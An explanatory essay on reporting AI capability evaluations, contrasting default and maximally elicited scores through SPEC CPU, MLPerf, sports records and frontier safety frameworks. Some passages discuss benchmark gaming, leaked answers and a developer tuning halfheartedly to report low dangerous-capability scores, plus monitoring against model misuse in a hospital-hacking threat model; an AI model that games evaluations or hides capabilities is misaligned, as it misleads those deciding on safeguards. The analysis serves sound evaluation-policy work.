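> The highest observed success rate was 67% (134 of 200 tasks). The evaluators' own engineer obtained this result in six weeks, with up to ten attempts per task and 20 million tokens per attempt. The engineer did no fine-tuning, and cheating counted as failure. For safety decisions, the assumed rate is up to 80% until the next test in six months. This allowance covers small criminal groups without access to the weights.

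The label separates the measured 67% from the 80%, which is a judgment. The evaluators would have to explain the 13-point margin, and it should be wider if they left out a promising method or if scores were still rising at the budget limit.

Another team can test the margin, as METR's guidelines suggest. If it spends six more weeks on Marten 3 and reaches 72%, the highest observed score rises but stays within the margin. If it reaches 83%, the margin was too small, and the evaluators should also reconsider the margins they gave to other models. If it fails to beat 67%, the result adds some confidence, provided that the team was free to try different methods.

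When a model never succeeds, "not observed in 100 attempts with this setup" is better than "cannot". Evaluators can add that the result is consistent with a success rate of up to about 3% per attempt. If they have no good argument for a margin, they should say that they claim no upper bound.

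## How computing benchmarks separate standard from tuned results

A label like the one for Marten 3 only helps if companies print it, and a company with a high score to advertise may prefer not to. Computer makers have had the same temptation since the 1980s, because higher benchmark scores help sell machines and engineers have many ways to raise them. SPEC CPU, MLPerf and the Sort Benchmark all separate standard results from specially tuned ones, but they define the categories differently, and their rules haven't always worked.

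### SPEC's base and peak scores

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) is a nonprofit whose members include computer makers, software companies and universities. Its SPEC CPU benchmark measures how fast a computer runs programs such as a chess engine and a database. SPEC supplies these programs as source code, and testers use a compiler to translate them into instructions for their own processor. The compiler's many settings can change how fast the same program runs on the same machine.

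In its guide to the 2017 version, SPEC (2024) explains that the possible choices range from no optimization to rewriting the source code. Any point in that range might seem arbitrary to people interested in a different one, so SPEC allows two points. The current version, released in May 2026, keeps both.

A SPEC suite is a group of up to 14 programs that together produce one overall score. For the base score, testers must use the same settings for all programs in a suite that are written in the same language. For the peak score, they may choose different settings for each program. They may also compile a program, run it on practice data to see which parts are used most, and compile it again with that information, which SPEC forbids in base. SPEC also forbids base settings that let the compiler assume something the source code doesn't guarantee, because the program can crash or give wrong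 answers if the assumption is false.

Both scores use the same formula. In the speed suites, each program gets the ratio

r = time on a reference machine / time on the tested machine

and the overall score is the geometric mean of the n ratios, (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n). Testers run each program three times and use the median, or twice and use the slower run, so they can't report a lucky best run.

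SPEC wants base to reflect the performance available to a user who cares about speed but doesn't want to spend time tuning each program. A base score can still be tuned, because the rules let a company try many combinations of settings and keep whichever does best across the suite. In AI terms, base is closer to using one carefully chosen prompt and harness for a whole benchmark than to what a customer gets without changing anything. Peak would be like using a separate prompt for every task.

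### Why the base score became compulsory

SPEC's first suite included matrix300, a program meant to test a machine's memory. A new compiler then reorganized the program's matrix operations so that the processor rarely had to wait for data. The score rose sharply because of special settings that the testers used only for matrix300 and one other program in the suite.

Around the end of 1993, Tech Monitor reported that SPEC had adopted parts of a Hewlett-Packard proposal to curb such "arcane" optimizations. Companies would have to report a baseline score with every peak score. SPEC then retreated and asked only that companies make the baseline available. About a year later, Tech Monitor quoted an industry newsletter that had looked for baseline scores in press releases and product materials since the previous July and found no vendor that included them.

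One newsletter's search isn't a thorough survey, but SPEC stopped relying on voluntary reporting soon afterwards. In *What's New for the CPU95 Benchmarks*, SPEC announced that every report must include a baseline and could add a peak result. To discourage long and obscure lists of settings, it also limited the baseline to four compiler options, a number it admitted was arbitrary. The base rules for 2026 no longer have that limit. SPEC's *Metrics* (1995) explains that there are two results because some people test every compiler option and others use the standard ones, so no single score can represent them all.

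For the 2017 and 2026 versions, SPEC requires anyone who uses a result in public to give the base score for that suite. It lists no required score for the retired 2000 and 2006 versions. A company may still publish an estimated peak score without a base score, but it must print "est." or "estimated" beside every such number, and SPEC doesn't allow it to put the label in a footnote instead.

### How far apart the two scores are

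By mid-November 2026, SPEC had published 121 results for the integer speed suite of SPEC CPU 2026. In 57 of them peak was higher than base, by a median of 3.3%. These four show the range:

| Machine and processor | Base | Peak | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell PowerEdge R9825, AMD EPYC 9586F | 8.39 | 9.47 | +12.9% |
| ASUS RS720A-E13, AMD EPYC 9965 | 8.46 | 8.96 | +5.9% |
| Cisco UCS XE130c, Intel Xeon 6513P-B | 2.76 | 2.78 | +0.7% |
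| xFusion 2158H V8, AMD EPYC 9115 | 3.36 | 3.33 | −0.9% |

The ASUS machine scores 0.8% higher than the Dell on base, which is practically a tie, but the Dell scores 5.7% higher on peak. If Dell could print its peak score beside the ASUS machine's base score, it would appear to lead by 12%.

The gap also varies between programs on the same machine. In a result that SPEC (2026) published for an IEIT server, tuning made the database program SQLite 6% faster but did not change the speed of ntest, a game-playing program.

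Of the other 64 results, 32 have no peak score, 31 have a peak score identical to the base score, and one is the xFusion result in the table. SPEC lets testers who haven't done any extra tuning publish their base score as peak, so the identical scores probably don't mean that tuning was useless. Dell's PowerEdge R7725 with two EPYC 9965 processors appears once with 8.20 for both scores and once with a base of 8.16 and a peak of 8.47. An elicitation gap of zero in an AI report would be just as ambiguous unless readers knew whether anyone had tried to raise the score.

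### Telling a general improvement from a trick

Even in peak, SPEC bans any "benchmark special", an optimization tuned so narrowly to a SPEC program that it wouldn't reasonably help real software. Under the 2026 rules, a compiler breaks this ban if it detects a SPEC program by its name or another SPEC-specific sign, contains parts of the program's source code or data, or relies on information that could only have come from studying the program beforehand.

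A company can defend an optimization by showing that it helps a real program written by someone else. It runs the program ten times with the optimization and ten times without it, and the median speed must improve by more than 1.75%. If the evidence is mixed or inconclusive, SPEC makes a judgment based on factors such as whether the conditions that trigger the optimization are too specific to occur in ordinary software, and whether an open-source compiler's developers have accepted it.

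Suppose a compiler speeds up SQLite by rearranging a certain kind of loop. It passes if it rearranges any loop of that kind and also makes an unrelated accounting program 3% faster, but fails if it checks for the name "sqlite" first.

A test like this could have helped settle whether Symbolica's harness for ARC-AGI-3 was general. The two sides could have run a different interactive task with and without the disputed prompts and compared the results.

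AI results are noisier than running times, though, so the test would cost more. Liu and Han found that an exact rerun changed the outcome on 13% of the hard software problems they tested. At that rate, the margin of error on a difference between two setups is about 1.96 × √(0.13/n), where n is the number of pairs of runs. Getting the margin down to 1.75 percentage points takes about 1,600 pairs. AI evaluators would therefore need either a much larger threshold than SPEC's or the money for many more runs.

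### The Intel compiler case

In February 2024, SPEC added a warning to over 2,600 existing SPEC CPU 2017 results, according to Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks*. SPEC had ruled that Intel's compiler used advance knowledge of one program's code and data to speed it up in a way that had "narrow applicability". The program, xalancbmk, converts XML documents into web pages. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) quotes the warning in full.

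Speeding up one program can noticeably raise an overall score. The integer suites of SPEC CPU 2017 have ten programs each, so doubling the speed of one multiplies the geometric mean by 2^(1/10), a gain of about 7%. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* estimates that Intel's compiler optimization raised its score by a single-digit percentage. It compares a server tested with the old compiler to one that had a newer, faster processor and a compiler without the optimization. The newer server was faster on nine of the ten programs but clearly slower on xalancbmk.

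SPEC left the results in its database for historical reference, although the press reported that it had "invalidated" them. It said that it would publish no more results using the optimization. By then, this had little effect on Intel, because its later compiler no longer included the optimization and its next generation of server processors was already on sale.

A computer maker could have followed the base rules, with the same settings for every program, and still published an inflated score, because the trick was inside the compiler. The label "base" describes how somebody ran the test and doesn't guarantee that no component was designed to inflate the score. An AI company could likewise run a model in the standard harness after training it on material very close to the test questions.

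SPEC has no independent auditor and assumes that testers are honest, but rivals can check their results. If a company publicizes a score, any SPEC member can ask for the raw result file, and the company has ten working days to supply it. In SPEC's example, a company advertises a score of 1,000, and the file shows that its machine needed 50 chips. A competitor may then point out in public that its own machine scored 999 with 25. Each result must also name the compiler and its version, which is how ServeTheHome could work out which generation of results had the problem. Similarly, if an AI evaluator discovers that a harness has been leaking answers, it can correct old scores only if the records include the harness version used for each test.

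### MLPerf and the Sort Benchmark

MLPerf measures how fast computer systems train AI models or run finished ones. Its organizer, the industry consortium MLCommons, sorts entries into a Closed and an Open division. In tests of finished models, Closed entrants must use a model equivalent to the official one and reach a set accuracy. They may store the model's numbers at lower precision but may not retrain it. Open entrants may retrain the model or replace it with another.

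Suppose a chip processes 1,000 images a second with the official model and 3,000 with a smaller model that the chip's maker designed for the same job. The 1,000 figure belongs in the Closed division, and readers can use it to compare chips. The 3,000 figure belongs in the Open division because some of the gain comes from the smaller model.

A company's engineers can still spend months tuning their software for each test in MLPerf's Closed division. MLPerf limits what entrants may change, whereas SPEC's base rules limit how finely they may tune. AI evaluators who borrow the word "closed" would therefore have to say which parts of the setup they hold fixed. Entrants can also submit to just one division, so MLPerf's two divisions don't guarantee two scores for the same system.

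When a company publicly compares results from different divisions, MLCommons requires it to identify the difference in the main text, table or figure. The company must also explain what would disqualify the Open result from the Closed division. Under the rules for running finished models, companies may use the plain phrase "MLPerf result" only for Closed results and must call Open results "MLPerf Open". This is a good way to deal with dropped labels, because Closed results need no extra word and anyone who leaves out "Open" is breaking a rule.

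The Sort Benchmark, a competition to sort very large amounts of data, has separate Daytona and Indy categories. A Daytona entry must be a general-purpose sorting program. An Indy entry only has to handle the competition's own format, in which every record is 100 bytes long and the first 10 bytes determine its place. In 2016, Tencent used a cluster of 512 machines to sort 44.8 terabytes a minute in the Daytona category and 60.7 in Indy, so specializing increased the speed by about 35%.

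Daytona entrants must also show that their program doesn't depend on evenly spread data, by sorting a skewed data set in no more than twice the time an even one takes. This check takes less work than SPEC's because it changes the input instead of requiring a new application. For an AI harness, evaluators could rename the tools or change the layout of the tasks and measure how much the score drops. A harness whose gains disappear would go in an Indy category, where it might still produce useful ideas.

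### What AI evaluators could copy

The most useful rule is SPEC's requirement that every result include an ordinary, or "base", score. More than half of the 121 integer speed results have no separate peak score, but readers can still compare the machines because they all have base scores. AI companies could likewise advertise a tuned result or skip it, as long as they also ran the standard setup.

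Under similar rules, AI companies would have to print their standard and tuned scores in the same place. A rule like SPEC's would have stopped OpenAI from advertising GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 without the lower score from the standard harness, and under one like MLCommons's it couldn't have left the change of harness to a footnote. SPEC can impose such conditions because testers accept them in the benchmark's license. The owner of an AI benchmark that anyone can download and use freely can't enforce them on companies. An owner who keeps the tasks hidden can, because that owner decides who gets an official score.

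SPEC's rules on unfinished products would also help. A company may publish a result for an unreleased system, but customers must be able to get every part within three months. If the company learns that the finished system will be more than 1.75% slower overall, it must publish a new result, and the old one no longer complies with the rules. OpenAI's announcement of o3 would have failed on timing alone, since the model came out nearly four months later. A similar rule for AI scores would need a wider margin than 1.75%.

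SPEC's disclosure rule is harder for AI evaluators to copy. It asks for enough detail that someone else can obtain the same parts and get nearly the same score. This works because testers can license the programs and buy the hardware. An outsider can't rerun a hidden AI test, and a company may change or withdraw a model it serves over the internet. Evaluators can publish the harness, settings and costs, but most readers would have to trust an independent body to check the rest.

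### Tests of models that no customer receives

SPEC treats every published score as a declaration that other people can get the same performance. Peak scores are tuned, but they must meet this condition too, so SPEC excludes experimental methods and components that customers can't buy.

A test of dangerous abilities may need systems that customers can't use, which SPEC excludes. Marten 3's ceiling of 67% came from a research version without safeguards that was unavailable to customers. Rules like SPEC's would require the evaluators to discard that result, although it might be the best available evidence of what someone could do with stolen weights. MLPerf's approach is more suitable. It labels systems as available, as previews, or as research, development or internal systems, so a prototype can have an official result without anyone mistaking it for a product.

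The ban on benchmark specials would also need to change. Evaluators should still reject a score that depends on leaked answers, because it doesn't measure what the model could do in a real attack. But they may want to fine-tune a model narrowly for hacking, since an attacker has no reason to care whether the training helps with anything else.

A computer maker wants a high score, so SPEC requires the lower one and writes its rules to prevent exaggeration. An AI developer may instead want a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, because a high one could lead to costly safeguards. If the tuned result is optional, that developer can leave it out, or tune the model halfheartedly and report a small gap between the two results. SPEC's rules would allow both, since a computer maker that publishes a weak tuned score hurts only its own sales.

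## How sports and games separate assisted from unassisted records

SPEC's base and peak scores usually come from the same machine, tested by the same company, whereas assisted and unassisted records in sport often belong to different people, and a rule change can remove someone's best performance from the main list. Speedrunners and powerlifters keep separate records and compete for both. Cycling split its hour record in two and merged it again 14 years later. Swimming banned a type of suit but kept the records set in it on the ordinary list.

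### Live and tool-assisted speedruns

Speedrunners try to finish a video game as fast as possible. In a live run, a person plays in real time, and one slip near the end can ruin the attempt. Top players may need thousands of attempts to improve their best time.

Someone making a tool-assisted speedrun works much more slowly. They run the game in an emulator, a program that imitates the console, and advance it one frame (about a sixtieth of a second) at a time, choosing which buttons to press for each frame. If a jump goes wrong, they return to a saved point and try something else. The result is a list of button presses, which the emulator plays back at normal speed.

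Tool-assisted and live speedruns need different proof. Anyone with the same game and emulator can replay a tool-assisted run and check whether it finishes in the stated time. Hobbyists have also built devices that feed the recorded button presses into a real console. A live run happens only once, so volunteer moderators examine a video and decide whether the player used a permitted console, emulator and controller. AI evaluations are usually closer to live runs. A model may answer differently when rerun, so the rerun can't show what happened the first time.

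Live and tool-assisted records can be very close, as in *Super Mario Bros.* The game's most popular category allows glitches and hidden shortcuts, and players complete only 8 of the 32 levels. Niftski set a live record of 4 minutes 54.299 seconds on 31 October 2026. The fastest tool-assisted run takes 4:54.032, but it requires pressing left and right at the same time, which a standard controller doesn't allow and the live rules forbid. The fastest tool-assisted run that follows the live rules, finished in 2019, takes 4:54.265.

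Which of the two assisted runs we use makes a large difference to the gap. Niftski is 0.267 seconds behind the unrestricted run but only 0.034 seconds, or two frames, behind the one that follows the live rules. The second gap has almost closed:

| Live record set in | Time | Behind the 2019 tool-assisted run |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 4:54.948 | 0.683 seconds |
| September 2023 | 4:54.631 | 0.366 seconds |
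| December 2025 | 4:54.415 | 0.150 seconds |
| June 2026 | 4:54.365 | 0.100 seconds |
| October 2026 | 4:54.299 | 0.034 seconds |

Live players got there partly by copying the assisted runs. The flagpole glitch, which saves time at the end of a level, appeared in tool-assisted runs for years while players thought it impossible in real time. In September 2016, somebody published a method that a person could perform reliably, and a player used it in a world record the next month. The person who made the 4:54.032 run worked out another shortcut in 2018, but most people considered it too hard for live play until Niftski used it in the September 2023 record.

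An assisted result can therefore show what unassisted players may achieve later, but only if they can learn the technique. Players learned the flagpole glitch, but no amount of practice will let them press left and right together on a standard controller. An AI model's elicited ceiling can include both kinds of gain. A forecast has to separate them, because ordinary customers may soon get a method of managing memory but won't get a version of the model with its safeguards off.

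Speedrunners also have a good idea of where the ceiling is, whereas nobody can calculate the highest score a model could get on a hacking test. In *Super Mario Bros.*, most levels can end only at intervals of 21 frames, so a player who finishes slightly early has to wait for the next interval. This leaves few possible times for each level, and players have worked out the best one for each. They believe that 4:54.265 is the fastest possible time for the game under the rules for live play.

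The live category still depends on equipment. LeKukie, who set the June 2026 record, had played on a Brazilian console that runs slightly slower than the North American one until other players donated better hardware. The rules have also changed. From October 2025, players could switch between a keyboard and a controller during a run. A vote in early 2026 banned this, but the moderators reversed the ban in July after a public quarrel. Two leading players who used the method had been consultants on the vote.

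### Cycling's hour record, split and reunited

The hour record is the greatest distance a cyclist has ridden alone on a track in one hour. Eddy Merckx of Belgium rode 49.431 km in 1972. Over the next 24 years, riders adopted solid disc wheels, aerodynamic handlebars and new riding positions. In 1996, Chris Boardman of Britain rode 56.375 km in the "Superman" position, with his arms stretched out in front of him.

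The Union Cycliste Internationale (UCI), cycling's governing body, then banned that position. In September 2000, it announced that under its newer equipment rules Boardman's record had become "virtually impossible to beat", according to the press release reprinted in Bikemagic's *The UCI has given it to Eddy Merckx, circa 1972, instead. Why?* (2000). It therefore created two records. The main one, the UCI Hour Record, went back to Merckx's distance, and challengers had to use equipment similar to his. Boardman kept the other, officially called the Best Hour Performance and often the "best human effort", which allowed modern equipment within the current rules. BikeRadar's *UCI simplifies rules for Hour Record athletes* says the UCI wanted to keep the main record a contest between riders rather than equipment.

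When Anna Millward of Australia broke the women's hour record in October 2000, a UCI official told reporters that the rules required both wheels to be the same size, with at least 18 spokes and a rim no more than 13 mm deep (Cyclingnews' *World Hour Record attempt* (2001)).

Boardman attempted the restricted record that same month and beat Merckx by 10 meters, with 49.441 km. The Open University's *4.3 Removing the technology* uses his two rides to show the effect of technology. They are unusually comparable because the same man rode on the same track in Manchester. He went 6.9 km, or 14%, farther in 1996, but he was four years older by the second ride, so the equipment and position may not account for all of the difference. The AI equivalent is an elicitation gap measured on one model with two setups, when the model itself has also changed somewhat between tests.

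In 2000, the UCI made the most highly tuned setup of 1972 the default for its hour record, so it would be wrong to call that record unassisted. Merckx had used the best equipment he could get in 1972. His bicycle weighed 5.5 kg, and its chain and handlebars had holes drilled in them to save weight.

Ondřej Sosenka of the Czech Republic was the only other man to break the restricted record, riding 49.700 km in 2005. At least one other man, the British rider Michael Hutchinson, tried and failed in 2003. Women broke their version four times between October 2000 and October 2003, but nobody broke it again before the rules changed. Nobody beat Boardman's 56.375 km in the other category either.

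In May 2014, the UCI ended the division and let riders use any bicycle that met the rules for track endurance races. According to Cyclingnews' *New UCI rules bring life back to cycling's Hour Record*, UCI president Brian Cookson argued that sports equipment should benefit from new technology and that the change would make the record attractive again. The same article attributes the loss of interest in the record to the 2000 rule.

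Riders responded quickly. Eight men attempted the record in the nine months from September 2014, and five of them broke it. The UCI counted eight men and five women who had tried by mid-2018. Men had made 26 attempts by October 2022, according to a broader count that includes less famous riders. Eight succeeded, according to the UCI's list of records, compared with two in the 14 years of the restricted record.

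Cycling's hour record is the strongest case against keeping separate records. Having two categories divided the prestige, and few riders wanted either title. Riders came back once there was only one category, a revival the UCI credits to the rule change.

However, merging the categories had less effect than the numbers suggest, because the UCI also set an easy target. It kept Sosenka's 49.7 km as the distance to beat, reasoning that his bicycle would also have been legal under the new rules. Riders could therefore use disc wheels and aerodynamic handlebars to beat a distance set without them. Jens Voigt, at 43, beat it by 1.4 km at the first attempt. Attempts by leading professionals became less common as the record rose. Filippo Ganna of Italy reached 56.792 km in October 2022 and still held the record in September 2026, when *Gaat Filippo Ganna voor 57km in een uur?* (Het is Koers!, 2026)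 reported that he would try again only if somebody else broke it.

The old categories were also badly designed. One required a kind of bicycle that nobody used in ordinary track races, so manufacturers had little reason to pay for an attempt. The other's record had been set in a riding position that the UCI later banned. The two categories might have lasted if the restricted one had been based on ordinary track bicycles and the open one had a record that riders could still beat.

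Some riders valued the restricted version of the Hour Record. The Swiss champion Fabian Cancellara had been preparing to attempt it on a Merckx-style bicycle when the rules changed. He told VeloUK (2014) that its whole appeal for him was that "you are competing against riders from the past". The unified rules removed that comparison because the permitted equipment can change from one year to the next. A UCI source quoted in Cycling Weekly's *Hour Record rule change* said the intention was to have a single record under "whatever rules are in force at the time".

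In the merger, the UCI restored the cancelled records of the 1980s and 1990s but did not require riders to beat them to set a new record. Voigt's official record of 51.110 km was therefore 41 meters shorter than a distance Francesco Moser had ridden in 1984. The official record stayed below Boardman's 1996 ride until Ganna beat both.

For AI evaluators, the main danger is a default that never changes. A standard setup from 2023, with no tools and no written reasoning, would still allow comparisons with the models of that year. But it would soon bear little resemblance to how people use current models, and companies would have no reason to care about the result. Unlike cycling, which can't retest Merckx under new equipment rules, evaluators can update the default and keep the comparison by running one or two older models in the new setup.

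### Swimming left its suit-era records on the list

In February 2008, Speedo introduced the LZR Racer, a swimsuit made partly of polyurethane. It compressed the body and trapped air, which helped the swimmer float. Rivals soon made suits entirely of polyurethane. At the 2009 world championships in Rome, swimmers set 43 world records. FINA, the sport's governing body (now called World Aquatics), had just voted to require woven fabric and limit how much of the body a suit could cover, starting on 1 January 2010.

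FINA didn't remove the existing records or put them in a category of their own. The swimmers had followed the rules of the time, and cancelling their records would have been hard on them. But everyone who came later had to beat those times without the suits. These four records all date from Rome:

| Event | Record set in 2009 | Swimmer | Time until somebody beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's 100 m butterfly | 49.82 | Michael Phelps | 10 years |
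| Men's 100 m freestyle | 46.91 | César Cielo | 13 years |
| Women's 200 m freestyle | 1:52.98 | Federica Pellegrini | 14 years |
| Men's 400 m freestyle | 3:40.07 | Paul Biedermann | Over 15 years |

Biedermann, a German swimmer, set a 200-meter freestyle record of 1:42.00 in Rome wearing an all-polyurethane suit. Two years later, in a woven suit, he swam the same event at the world championships in 1:44.88. His fitness may also have changed, so the 2.8% difference is only a rough guide to how much the suit helped.

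Mixing the records put later swimmers at a disadvantage. At the 2012 Olympics, Sun Yang of China won the 400 meters in 3:40.14, missing Biedermann's record by 0.07 seconds. It was the fastest swim in the event since the suit ban. The official list didn't recognize such swims separately, so swimming publications kept their own lists of "textile bests."

The list also gave a misleading picture of the sport's progress. After the burst of records in 2008 and 2009, nobody broke a world record in a 50-meter pool until July 2011, so a reader who didn't know about the suits might have concluded that swimmers had stopped improving. An AI leaderboard can give the same false impression if its operators keep a score from a withdrawn setup and then test newer models under stricter conditions. For example, OpenAI's December 2024 preview of o3 outscored the released version on ARC-AGI-1, so a chart that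 put both in one series would have shown performance falling.

A label beside each record would have avoided most of this without taking anything away from the 2009 swimmers, but FINA would have had to decide how much help from a suit required a label. Swimmers had worn full-body fabric suits for years before 2008, and the LZR Racer was only partly polyurethane.

### Powerlifting kept both categories alive

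Powerlifters compete in the squat, the bench press and the deadlift. In equipped lifting, they wear very tight suits and shirts that resist stretching as the weight comes down and then help push it back up. In classic, or raw, lifting, they may use a belt, knee sleeves and wrist wraps but not supportive suits or shirts.

Supportive shirts make a very large difference in the bench press. The highest lift in any federation is 659 kg with a shirt, by Jimmy Kolb in 2025, and the highest raw lift listed is 355 kg, by Julius Maddox. The 304 kg gap doesn't measure the shirt's effect, because different men made the two lifts. An elicitation gap calculated from one company's default score and another company's ceiling would have the same problem.

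The International Powerlifting Federation (IPF) has held equipped world championships since 1973 but added classic ones only in 2012. The first classic event drew 168 lifters from 31 countries. Classic lifting has since become the more popular form at most levels, partly because it costs less and takes simpler preparation, but the equipped championships have continued. The World Games, a competition for sports outside the Olympics, offered only equipped powerlifting from 1981 until it added classic events in 2025.

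Some lifters have competed in both the equipped and classic categories. Sergey Fedosienko of Russia won a world title in each in 2012, and the American Bonica Brown won both titles in 2017, 2018 and 2019. Unlike the restricted hour record, neither category requires obsolete equipment, and both give lifters current rivals and a championship to enter.

Powerlifting federations define "equipped" differently. The IPF permits suits and shirts with a single layer of fabric, while some other federations permit more, so a lifter's record may qualify for one federation's equipped category but not another's. AI evaluators likewise use "ceiling" to mean different things. Even the classic category allows some equipment, so rule-makers had to decide that a knee sleeve was ordinary clothing and a bench shirt was assistance.

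### The Donkey Kong dispute

Separate categories are useless if nobody can tell which one a performance belongs in. Twin Galaxies, an American organization that keeps video game records, had this problem with *Donkey Kong*. It listed scores from original arcade machines separately from scores set in MAME, an emulator. MAME players could save the game partway through and return to that point after a mistake, which an original machine doesn't allow.

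In February 2018, Jeremy Young, a moderator of a *Donkey Kong* forum, challenged three scores of over a million points that the well-known player Billy Mitchell had submitted as arcade results. Young argued that in the recordings, each new level appeared piece by piece the way the MAME emulator draws it, not the way the original machine does.

Twin Galaxies concluded in April 2018 that the recordings of two of the scores had not come from an unmodified original machine, but it did not establish that Mitchell had used MAME. It removed all of his scores and banned him. Mitchell denied cheating and sued for defamation, and an expert on his side argued that faulty or aging arcade hardware could have produced the same images. The two sides settled in January 2024, and Twin Galaxies restored his scores to a historical archive on its website.

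Other players had already beaten all three scores, so nobody doubted that a person could reach them. The dispute was about the machine, and the recordings alone couldn't settle it years later. A neutral inspection of the machine at the time of the attempt would have been much better evidence.

The same uncertainty can arise when a company submits a default score for an AI model. A transcript shows what the model wrote, but it may not show whether customers receive the same version or whether the company discarded worse runs. To support the "default" label, an independent evaluator needs to run or watch the test and log every attempt.

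### Why some divisions lasted

The cases differ in who draws the line and how they check it:

| Case | Who sets the boundary | How officials check it | Do people compete in both categories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Super Mario Bros.* | Volunteer moderators, for live runs | Video for live runs; replay for assisted ones | Yes |
| Hour record, 2000–2014 | UCI | Inspection of the bicycle before the ride | Rarely |
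| Swimming since 2010 | World Aquatics | List of approved suits | No, the old suits are banned |
| IPF powerlifting | IPF | List of approved equipment | Yes |
| *Donkey Kong* | Twin Galaxies | Recordings, later disputed | Yes, on arcade machines and emulators |

A powerful governing body didn't guarantee a successful division. The UCI could inspect every bicycle, yet hardly anyone tried to break either of its two records, while unpaid moderators run a speedrunning category with thousands of participants. It seems to matter more whether people have their own reasons to take part in each category. Five cases are too few to prove this, but it fits them better than the idea that separation itself drives people away.

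AI companies already have reasons to publish both kinds of result. A high ceiling is good advertising, and customers ask about ordinary performance. But if a default is so restrictive that no customer uses anything like it, customers will have no reason to ask about the default score, and companies will treat it as a formality.

### Where the comparison with sport fails

Sporting authorities restrict equipment to keep contests fair. Evaluators who rank companies' models have a similar aim, so they can borrow many of these rules. But tests of dangerous abilities measure what somebody could do with a model, so fairness between competitors is irrelevant. Unlike a swimmer, who can't race in a polyurethane suit, an attacker may still get into a network with an unapproved harness.

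A governing body can also change what people do by changing the rules. Once FINA banned the suits, nobody could win an official race in one. But attackers can use a method just as easily after an evaluator moves it out of the default category.

An AI model has no unassisted version. A powerlifter can lift without a bench shirt, but a model always needs a harness, so every default includes assistance that somebody chose to treat as normal.

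The forbidden button press in *Super Mario Bros.*, left and right together, is the simplest example of the difference. Moderators are right to exclude it from live records because players with standard controllers can't do it, so allowing it would be unfair. But a computer keyboard can register both directions at once. If finishing the game a quarter of a second sooner were dangerous, evaluators would have to assume that somebody would use a keyboard to do it.

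## Which record should decide whether a danger threshold is crossed?

A company deciding whether its model is too dangerous to release as it stands has to choose beforehand whether the default or the maximally elicited result will count, since the categories that keep a contest fair don't help with that decision. The choice can reverse the decision, because refusals, plain harnesses and single attempts all lower a score without making the model less useful to someone who gets around them.

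### From a threat to a safeguard

A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a company must have certain protections in place. Suppose a developer worries that criminals will use its model to break into hospital networks. It first defines the threat as a group with moderate skill, no inside help and enough money for 100 attempts on one hospital. It then builds a simulated hospital network as a test and sets the trigger score at a 10% chance that the group gets in. Since its testers may have missed a better method, the developer leaves a safety margin and adds safeguards at 5%, such as stricter refusals, monitoring that shuts down suspicious accounts and tighter security around the weights.

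The safeguards also need a test and a passing score. Under the if-then rule in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, if a measure of risk reaches its threshold, a measure of the safeguards must reach a matching threshold, and a company that can't meet it should pause development or release.

Companies' published frameworks are rarely this specific. All twelve companies in that study scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Without a trigger score, a company can wait until it has seen both the default and ceiling results to decide which one matters.

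### A 2% success rate and 100 attempts

Suppose the model gets into the simulated hospital in 2% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

A developer who uses the single-attempt score of 2%, which is below both the trigger and the margin, releases the model without further safeguards. One who uses the 87% that the group could achieve adds them. Both numbers are correct, but only the 87% fits the threshold, because the threat was a group that can make 100 attempts. Three attempts are enough to pass 5%, and six to pass 10%.

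To compare the two errors, suppose the safeguards cost $40 million and would prevent a break-in that costs $400 million. The safeguards pay for themselves if the chance of a break-in is above 40/400, or 10%. A trigger score can be based on that break-even probability.

| What the group can really do | Chance of a break-in | Expected loss without safeguards | Cost of the wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
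| Make one attempt | 2% | $8 million | $32 million spent for nothing |
| Make 100 attempts | 87% | $347 million | $307 million in avoidable losses |

With these figures, the developer should buy the safeguards if it thinks there is more than about a 9% chance that the group can make 100 attempts. Real harms are much harder to price, and some can't be undone, which is a reason to act on a smaller chance.

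The 87% assumes that the group can recognize a success, as hackers usually can, and that the attempts are independent. But the 2% could be an average over 50 hospitals, where the model always breaks into one and always fails at the other 49. A hundred attempts on one of those 49 would then all fail, but a group that doesn't care which hospital it hits could try all 50 and be certain of getting into one.

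Monitoring can reduce the group's chances a great deal. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that the developer notices a failed one and shuts the group out for good. Each attempt ends in success, in a detected failure, or in an undetected failure that lets the group try again. The chance that success comes first is about

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If the developer notices one failure in five, the group's chance falls from 87% to about 9%, which is just under the trigger but above the safety margin. To get below 5%, the developer would have to notice about two failures in five.

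This reduction belongs in the record of the safeguards. If the developer used the 9% to declare that the model had never crossed the threshold, it would have no obligation to keep the monitoring that produced the 9%. If the group stole the weights and ran the model on its own computers, the group's chance would return to 87%.

### What the frameworks and the EU code require

The main texts published in 2025 mostly favor testing a model the way an attacker would use it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 aims to approximate everything the attacker in its threat model could get from the model. OpenAI's evaluators are to use the highest settings, the best available harness and a version of the model that almost never refuses.

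Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 similarly treats a model as below a threshold only if researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's try to get useful results from it and fail. They test the model without its safety training, on the assumption that somebody may jailbreak or steal it. Anthropic also promised a new assessment once six months' worth of progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

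Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 put more weight on timing. The company sets an alert threshold that a model should reach before the critical level, early enough to allow for the time between rounds of tests. Its evaluators try to give the model a harness like those in the systems people will probably build with it, which is a looser aim than matching a particular attacker.

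Under the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, companies that sign must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. Their elicitation must match both the abilities of the attackers relevant to each risk and the context in which they expect the model to be used, including its harness and tools. Their safety margins must allow for the possibility that testing underestimated what the model can do. Of the four, this comes closest to requiring both records, though signatories don't have to publish a pair of scores.

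Companies often revise their frameworks, so wording from 2025 may no longer apply in December 2026. The framework study found that some revisions had weakened earlier commitments without clear justification. The wording can have legal consequences. Signing the EU code is one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear.

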